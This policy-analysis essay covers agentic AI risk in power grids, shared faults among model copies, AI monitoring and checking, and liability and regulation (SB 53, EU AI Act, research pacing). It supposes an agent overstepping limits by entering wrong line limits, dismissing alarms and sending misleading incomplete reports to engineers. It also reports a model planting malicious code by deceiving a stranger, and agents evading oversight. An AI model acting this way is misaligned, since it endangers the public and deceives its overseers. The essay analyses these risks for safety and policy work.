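A narrow load controller is a program that sets how much power each plant supplies. Here it minimizes cost within the line's limit by taking 400 megawatts from the dam and 100 from the gas plant. The limit costs the city $3,000 an hour, because each megawatt from the gas plant costs $30 an hour more than one from the dam. The controller may calculate that figure, but it can change only the output of the two plants, so it keeps the dam's supply at 400 megawatts.

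The controller can still cause an accident if a thermometer sticks or a programmer types 4,000 instead of 400. Engineers can list such faults in advance and fit a relay that disconnects the line when the current is too high, whatever the controller has calculated.

Now suppose the electricity company replaces the controller with a general agent. The company tells the agent to cut costs and gives it access to email, the maintenance schedule and the database of line limits. The limit still costs $3,000 an hour, or about $26 million a year, but the agent has many ways to reduce that cost.

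Some of them are excellent. The agent could pay factories to do more of their work at night. It could also point out that the cables can safely carry more power in cold, windy weather and ask the engineers to approve a higher limit for winter.

Other ways are dangerous. The agent could enter the winter limit in July, label the temperature alarm a faulty sensor, or send the extra power along an older line that has no relay. It could save money elsewhere by postponing the tree-cutting that keeps branches off the cables. If it lacked permission to do any of this, it could get an engineer to do it by sending a confident but incomplete report.

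These actions are intermediate steps towards the aim the company set, which is grade 2. None of them requires a broken part, a malicious user or a final goal of the agent's own. The relay would still protect the line from the dam, provided the agent could not change the relay's settings, directly or through the engineer. But it would do nothing about the uncut trees. That hazard was not on the list for the load controller, because the controller had no access to the maintenance schedule.

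The agents in the 2026 security tests got around obstacles in similar ways, although their assignment included breaking into computers. A grid agent with clear instructions might always ask the engineers first. The company would need evidence of that before handing over the database, and it can't get that evidence from the failure rates of relays and thermometers.

Official advice is far more cautious than this imaginary company's approach. In December 2025, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for operators of critical infrastructure. It explains that operators typically use narrow predictive models close to the equipment and language models in the business offices. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make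 safety decisions". It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure they can return to conventional automation or manual control.

Researchers are already building systems that would do more. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) counts at least five agent systems for planning or operating power grids. Some only advise a human operator, but more advanced ones can resolve dangerous situations on the grid themselves.

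*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) warns that a fluent report can describe a schedule that breaks the grid's limits without mentioning the violation. The paper proposes having trusted engineering software calculate the numbers and a separate check compare them with the physical limits before they reach the operator. The check would catch the use of the winter limit in July if it kept its own copy of the correct limits. It would probably miss the postponed tree-cutting, because no number in the power schedule would be wrong.

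CISA's main objection to language models is that they are unreliable and sometimes make things up. Better models will do this less, so companies may come to see CISA's advice as out of date. But the danger in the grid example may remain, because a more capable agent could find more ways around the limit.

### Shared faults among copies

A company can also install the same agent in 1,000 control rooms, which changes the analysis even if each copy is as reliable as the person it replaces. Suppose each of 1,000 human operators independently makes a serious error 1 percent of the time. Now suppose instead that 1,000 copies of an agent share one fault, which appears 1 percent of the time and affects all of them at once.

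| | 1,000 independent operators | 1,000 copies with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number failing | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that more than 30 fail together | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all fail together | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The average number of failures is the same, so an assessor who looked only at that would find no difference. But a country that can cope with ten failed control rooms at once may not be able to cope with a thousand. If the fault appeared on 1 percent of days, all the copies would fail together three or four times a year.

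Both columns are extreme cases. Human operators learn from the same manuals and make some of the same mistakes, while copies in different places receive different information and won't always fail together.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. They had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. A formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that the copies are worth:

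*independent forecasters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)*

Ten copies of a model are worth 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand copies are worth the same. Mixing different models lowered the correlation between their errors to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues tested small models on questions about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate how much errors overlap.

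They also found that part of the cause was training models to give the answers people prefer. In one model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Developers use it to make models more helpful and better behaved, so a method that improves each copy can also make the copies' mistakes more alike.

Buying agents from several suppliers may reduce risk less than a grid company would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures overstate the problem, because good forecasters also make similar errors when events are unpredictable. If two people each gave every flip of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated, although neither had made a mistake.

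Software is a better test, since a program is either right or wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and many of the programs failed in the same places. The experiment repeated one from the 1980s, in which programs that people had written separately also failed together. In another study, taking a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

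Shared faults can also combine with cascades, in which one failure causes the next. If copies of an agent at fifty electricity companies underestimated demand in the same heat wave, the first blackouts could push extra load onto neighboring grids whose agents had made the same error. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a correlation between failures doesn't by itself show that one caused another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence of correlated failures among agents in real use is still limited.

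### How agency can lower risk

An AI agent can refuse an order, whereas a bomb works for anyone who can set it off. If a dismissed employee logged in with an old password and ordered the grid to overload a line, a controller without a built-in limit would obey. An agent could notice that the order made no sense, decline it and alert the control room. Refusal is not dependable, because users can sometimes get around it by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps. It also creates a risk, since an agent might refuse a proper but unusual order in an emergency.

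Freedom to choose its own methods can also help an agent prevent accidents. If a thermometer on the line sticks at 20 degrees, a narrow controller that relies on it will keep loading the cables as they heat up. A general agent could compare the reading with the weather forecast and with readings from other lines, conclude that the thermometer is broken and call an engineer. It could do this even if the engineers who listed the hazards had not thought of that fault.

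After an accident, people can retrain an agent and send the correction to every copy, which is much faster than teaching the same lesson to a thousand human operators, some of whom will forget it. But a bad update would also reach every copy, so a cautious company would test each update in a few control rooms first. Developers also can't recall a model once they have released its weights for anyone to download.

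An agent can also explain what it did, and CISA recommends that operators ask AI systems to document how they reach decisions. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its action. An explanation is most useful when it includes something a person can check. For example, an engineer learns little from "the line is safe" but can quickly confirm that one thermometer reads 20 degrees while its neighbors read 45.

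AI can also find faults in other systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers can use the same ability, and according to the report it is uncertain whether they or defenders will gain more. The owner of a grid can at least use AI to search its own software for faults before connecting that software to anything.

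Companies can use this ability to have one AI system check another, but shared faults limit the benefit. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 1 percent of its decisions, and a second AI catches 90 percent of those errors. If the two fail independently, the error rate falls to 0.1 percent. If half of the agent's errors come from a weakness that both systems share, the checker misses all of those and still catches 90 percent of the rest, so the rate falls only to 0.55 percent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that models acting as judges are biased towards models that resemble them. A simple relay may therefore be a better second barrier than another language model, because it is very unlikely to fail for the same reason.

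### Does the risk depend on reaching AGI?

In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) summarizes the meeting. It concludes that the risks "emerge gradually" as reasoning, autonomy and scale increase, rather than depending on a single milestone such as AGI. Participants thought the leading systems of the time still worked largely as tools under human direction.

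The paper reports what participants said without testing it, but the grid example supports their conclusion. An agent could enter the wrong limit in July with only access to the database and enough skill to find the setting, even if it didn't match people at most cognitive tasks.

Gradual progress in AI can still produce sudden jumps in risk. When the company lets an agent edit a database it could previously only read, the agent can immediately use all the skill it has gained since the last assessment. The risk of a shared failure could also jump if a thousand control rooms switched to one model over a weekend. The Federation of American Scientists' paper also warns that some risks could emerge rapidly once systems operate with greater autonomy and generality.

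Such jumps are easier to prepare for than the arrival of AGI, whose date people may never agree on. Somebody has to grant the access or approve the switch, and can have the risk assessed first.

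## How law and regulation handle a technology that acts

Laws on dangerous technology usually regulate the people who make, own or use a machine, because the machine does nothing until one of them decides to use it. Nuclear controls and product liability both work this way, but they rely on assumptions that are only partly true of AI.

### Counting material and tracing defects

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody is diverting their nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors keep accounts:

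*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105 left. If inspectors measure only 97, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors also seal containers and install cameras, so they don't have to trust the plant's own records.

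This works because plutonium takes a large site to produce and can't be in two places at once. Training a leading AI model also takes a large site. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations or the European Commission designates them. California's threshold is ten times higher. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about a month to reach California's threshold, so inspectors could find such a project by its buildings and electricity use.

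A finished model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and an inventory won't reveal the theft. Counting computing power also doesn't show whether the model's owner has connected it to an email account or a power grid.

Product liability law applies after an accident and traces the harm to somebody who can pay. If a press crushes a worker's hand, a court asks whether the maker sold it with a defect or the employer removed its safety guard. This approach relies on the product leaving the factory in a fixed state and on only a few people being in a position to cause the harm.

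The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, extends these rules to software. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove one, and they must consider a product's ability to learn after its sale. But the directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, not a business's lost income. A firm that lost customers because of an agent's emails would have to rely on other laws.

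An agent also tends to have more makers than a press. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) describes a business that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and gives it access to a live database. The paper argues that the AI Act's division between a "provider", who develops a system, and a "deployer", who uses it, collapses here. This slightly overstates the problem, since a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties under the Act. But it can still be very hard to say who is at fault when the model, the loop and the permissions were each reasonable and only the combination did harm.

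### California's rules on unsupervised conduct

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, directly addresses AI that initiates action. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a leading model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes expert help with weapons of mass destruction, which a tool could provide, as well as two dangers that come from the model's own actions.

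One is "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This wording mostly avoids the question of whether a machine can commit a crime. Nobody has to prove that a model is a thief, only that a person who did the same thing would be one. (Theft by a person normally requires intent, so a court would still have to decide what intent to imagine.)

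The other danger is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Including this danger fills a gap in the engineers' usual method of assessing risk, which does not account for loss of control.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce these risks. They must cover models they use only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around its overseers, and must normally send the state a summary of those assessments every three months. All developers of leading models, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

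The reporting duty is much narrower than the definition of risk. Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in a real project probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the model deceived a stranger. The clause on deception applies only when a model deceives its own developer to escape control. A law meant to give early warning should cover cases like this, just as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes.

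### The EU's definition, stop button and code of practice

The AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but a system can easily meet this requirement without initiating action. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system that needs a person to enter every input still has enough autonomy if it generates the output by itself. Both AlphaFold and an always-on agent therefore meet the requirement.

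Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. The definition requires so little that agents are unlikely to fall outside the Act, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. The more serious problem is that the definition puts an agent and a passive predictor in the same category, so the Act has to distinguish between them elsewhere.

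Osmond and Jego object to dividing autonomy into levels. They say that autonomy comes from a change in structure, when developers put a model in a loop and give it tools, and that regulators should concentrate on permissions and the code around the model. They are right about permissions, but models running in a loop also have different degrees of autonomy. An invoice agent that asks before sending each email has less autonomy than one that doesn't.

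The Act addresses autonomy mainly by requiring human oversight of high-risk uses. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The oversight must also match the system's level of autonomy. In the grid example, a safe halt might mean handing control back to the narrow load controller.

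These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the human oversight duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

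A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, staff could have stopped the agents at any time, but the unsanctioned activity went on for about three days before anyone noticed. Knight Capital had only 45 minutes to stop its faulty trading software. Article 14 also requires providers to build in safeguards where technically feasible, and regulators could use that clause to require limits that stop an agent automatically.

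A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the code always requires them to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to do this, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

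The European Commission says in its answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates models for stricter duties, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. Considering these traits is more promising than the definition, because it lets regulators respond to what a model can do on its own as well as to the computing power used to train it.

### Who is responsible for an agent's choice?

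Suppose the invoice agent tries to collect a debt by falsely telling a customer's landlord that the customer is bankrupt, and the customer loses his shop. The manager never asked for the message, the company that sold her the agent never wrote a rule to produce it, and the model's developer had never heard of either business.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody we can justly blame for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, and nobody can fully foresee or control what such a machine will do.

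The gap is narrower than it looks, because liability rarely depends on having foreseen the exact harm. The owner of a vicious dog can be liable without knowing which visitor it will bite. Since the incidents of 2026, developers have known that agents sometimes set harmful intermediate goals, and a business that lets an agent use a mail account without limits takes a foreseeable risk. But in some cases the shopkeeper will lose his shop even though everyone took reasonable care, and he will still need compensation.

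Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that AI companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with AI laws should not protect them. Under this rule, the shopkeeper would get no compensation if everyone had been careful. If someone had been careless, he would have to prove it, mostly from records that the companies hold.

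Strict liability would make someone pay for harm caused by an AI agent whether or not they were careless. The common law has long treated the keepers of tigers this way. The main advantage of strict liability for AI agents is that courts would not need to work out why an agent chose as it did. It would also give companies a reason to prevent accidents that no rule covers.

Strict liability is weakest against the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 million. Compulsory insurance would help. The United States has required owners of nuclear reactors to insure them since 1957. Since the 1970s it has also required them to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, though it caps their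 liability.

Lawmakers would also have to decide who is strictly liable. If the developer paid all damages, companies might stop releasing models that anyone can download. If the deployer paid, a small firm would bear the cost of a fault in a model it could not inspect.

Another option is to treat an AI agent like an employee. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs it had forbidden. This rule suits a system that chooses its own means, as employees do. The shopkeeper could claim from the manager's firm because the agent was doing the job she gave it.

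The law currently treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. That person can still be liable for what the program does, as they could be for the actions of an agent. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travelers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

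The comparison with employees fails in the most dangerous cases. An employer is usually not liable for harm an employee causes after abandoning the job to pursue a project of their own. A system that set its own final goals would be doing the same thing. If courts applied the rule unchanged, a company would escape liability for the agents it controlled least.

The most radical option is to make the AI system a legal person that can own money and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed it. Supporters can point out that corporations are legal persons too, and that a victim could claim from the system's own funds without having to work out which of several companies was at fault.

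If AI agents were legal persons, a business could give a trading agent $10,000, let it lose $5 million of other people's money and tell the victims to sue the agent. Fines might not deter the agent either. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did hardly any better work when it would bring about outcomes they had ranked highly, so there is little reason to expect them to behave better to protect a bank balance. Courts or legislators would also have to decide whether a thousand copies of one model are one person or a thousand. And letting an AI system own property would give it power that people could otherwise withhold.

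The best of these options is probably to make the business that deploys an agent strictly liable for harm the agent causes, and to require insurance for dangerous uses. The business could then recover the money from a developer whose carelessness caused the harm. This would compensate the shopkeeper without anyone having to decide whether the agent made a choice.

### Slowing down AI research

Patent law determines who may own an invention, but it doesn't limit what AI may invent. Regulators usually review an invention only after it exists. A drug agency can judge a new drug the same way whether a chemist or a model designed it, because nobody may sell the drug before trials. But people can use an attack on encryption as soon as someone publishes it, and better methods for building AI may speed up the next round of research before any regulator has seen them.

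Proposals to control invention focus on the pace of AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

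On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would take two steps on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident led to the decision, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

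Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic describes this commitment as an experiment. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

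Forecasters expect the steps to have small effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the median case, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting period would do more if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress:

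| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Researchers lose little during a wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would make research 20 percent faster. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose only 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 7 days. These losses add up over many models.

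Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates don't independently confirm each other. But a rough calculation also suggests that the effect is limited. If six more generations of Claude follow after self-improvement takes off, as Häggström imagines, six 14-day waits would cause at most 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each one. Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

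This criticism is fair if the aim is to delay AI by years. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and nothing he has announced would add nearly that much time. The steps have other uses, though. Six weeks is long enough to improve the security around a model's weights, and two weeks gives testers a chance to find a dangerous tendency before the model helps build its successor. Lifland adds that the waiting period is good practice for longer ones.

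*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They are AI's closest equivalent to the IAEA's inspectors. A waiting period would need them because nobody outside a company can otherwise tell which model its researchers are using. Lifland supports all three proposals but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown.

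### American testing and international proposals

The United States has moved towards testing before release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

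A licensing system can be a good idea, but companies need to know what they have to prove, and the public needs to know whether the tests are any good. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Tests before release also come too late for some risks from invention. For example, Anthropic's attack on lattice encryption came from models it had not released. SB 53 handles this better because it covers internal use.

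International proposals are further from becoming law. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) describes a report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. Jerome Glenn chaired the panel, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel recommended a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, a global observatory and a system for certifying safe AGI. It also asked governments to consider a UN convention and an international agency. Because people disagree about what counts as AGI, certification would be easier to apply to particular abilities and permissions.

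On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that the signatories, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

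The Paris Call has no body with the right to enter and inspect sites, which is what makes nuclear inspections work. The shared alerts could still be valuable, because a fault in one widely used model can appear in many countries at once. Amodei notes that the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

### What each of the four views would support

People who disagree about what AI is tend to favor different laws. The table lists the measures that best fit each view.

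| View | Measures that fit it best | Measures it gives reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is a new kind of technology | Limits on training, waiting periods, power to block a model, international inspections | Relying on lawsuits after the harm |
| AI stays a tool | Rules for particular uses, limits on permissions, resilience | Trying to keep capable models out of most people's hands |
| Earlier technologies already acted, chose and invented | Existing licenses, audits, liability and automatic cut-offs, adapted to AI | An entirely separate body of law for AI |
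| AI can invent without acting | Stricter liability and limits for general systems that act autonomously, guardrails, public money for non-agentic AI | Rules that treat passive and autonomous systems alike |

People who think AGI is a new kind of technology have the strongest reason to act before anyone builds it, because they doubt that people could correct a mistake afterwards. They disagree about how far to go. Amodei rejects a pause, Lifland wants one, and Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

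Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as only one of many defenses and want resilience to become central. A waiting period at one company would do little to protect a hospital whose software is easy to attack. But resilience alone would not help the maintainer of a small software project recognize that several friendly strangers were all the same AI agent.

All four groups could accept a duty to report serious incidents and near misses. People who fear a loss of control would get warnings, and people who think that fear is exaggerated would get evidence to support their view. The groups could also agree to require businesses to keep records of agents' instructions and actions, because without these records nobody can tell whether an agent acted on its own initiative or on a user's instruction.

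Whether an agent is a tool, an employee or something new, a business has no grounds for escaping liability by blaming its software. A person or company decided to switch the agent on, and the law can require that person or company to be identifiable and insured.

For critical systems such as power grids, people who disagree about how to regulate AGI could still accept independent tests before an agent gets new permissions, and limits that halt it automatically. Engineers have long fitted relays that shut down machines nobody regards as agents. The main dispute would then be whether a government should be able to stop a company from training a model before anyone has connected it to anything.
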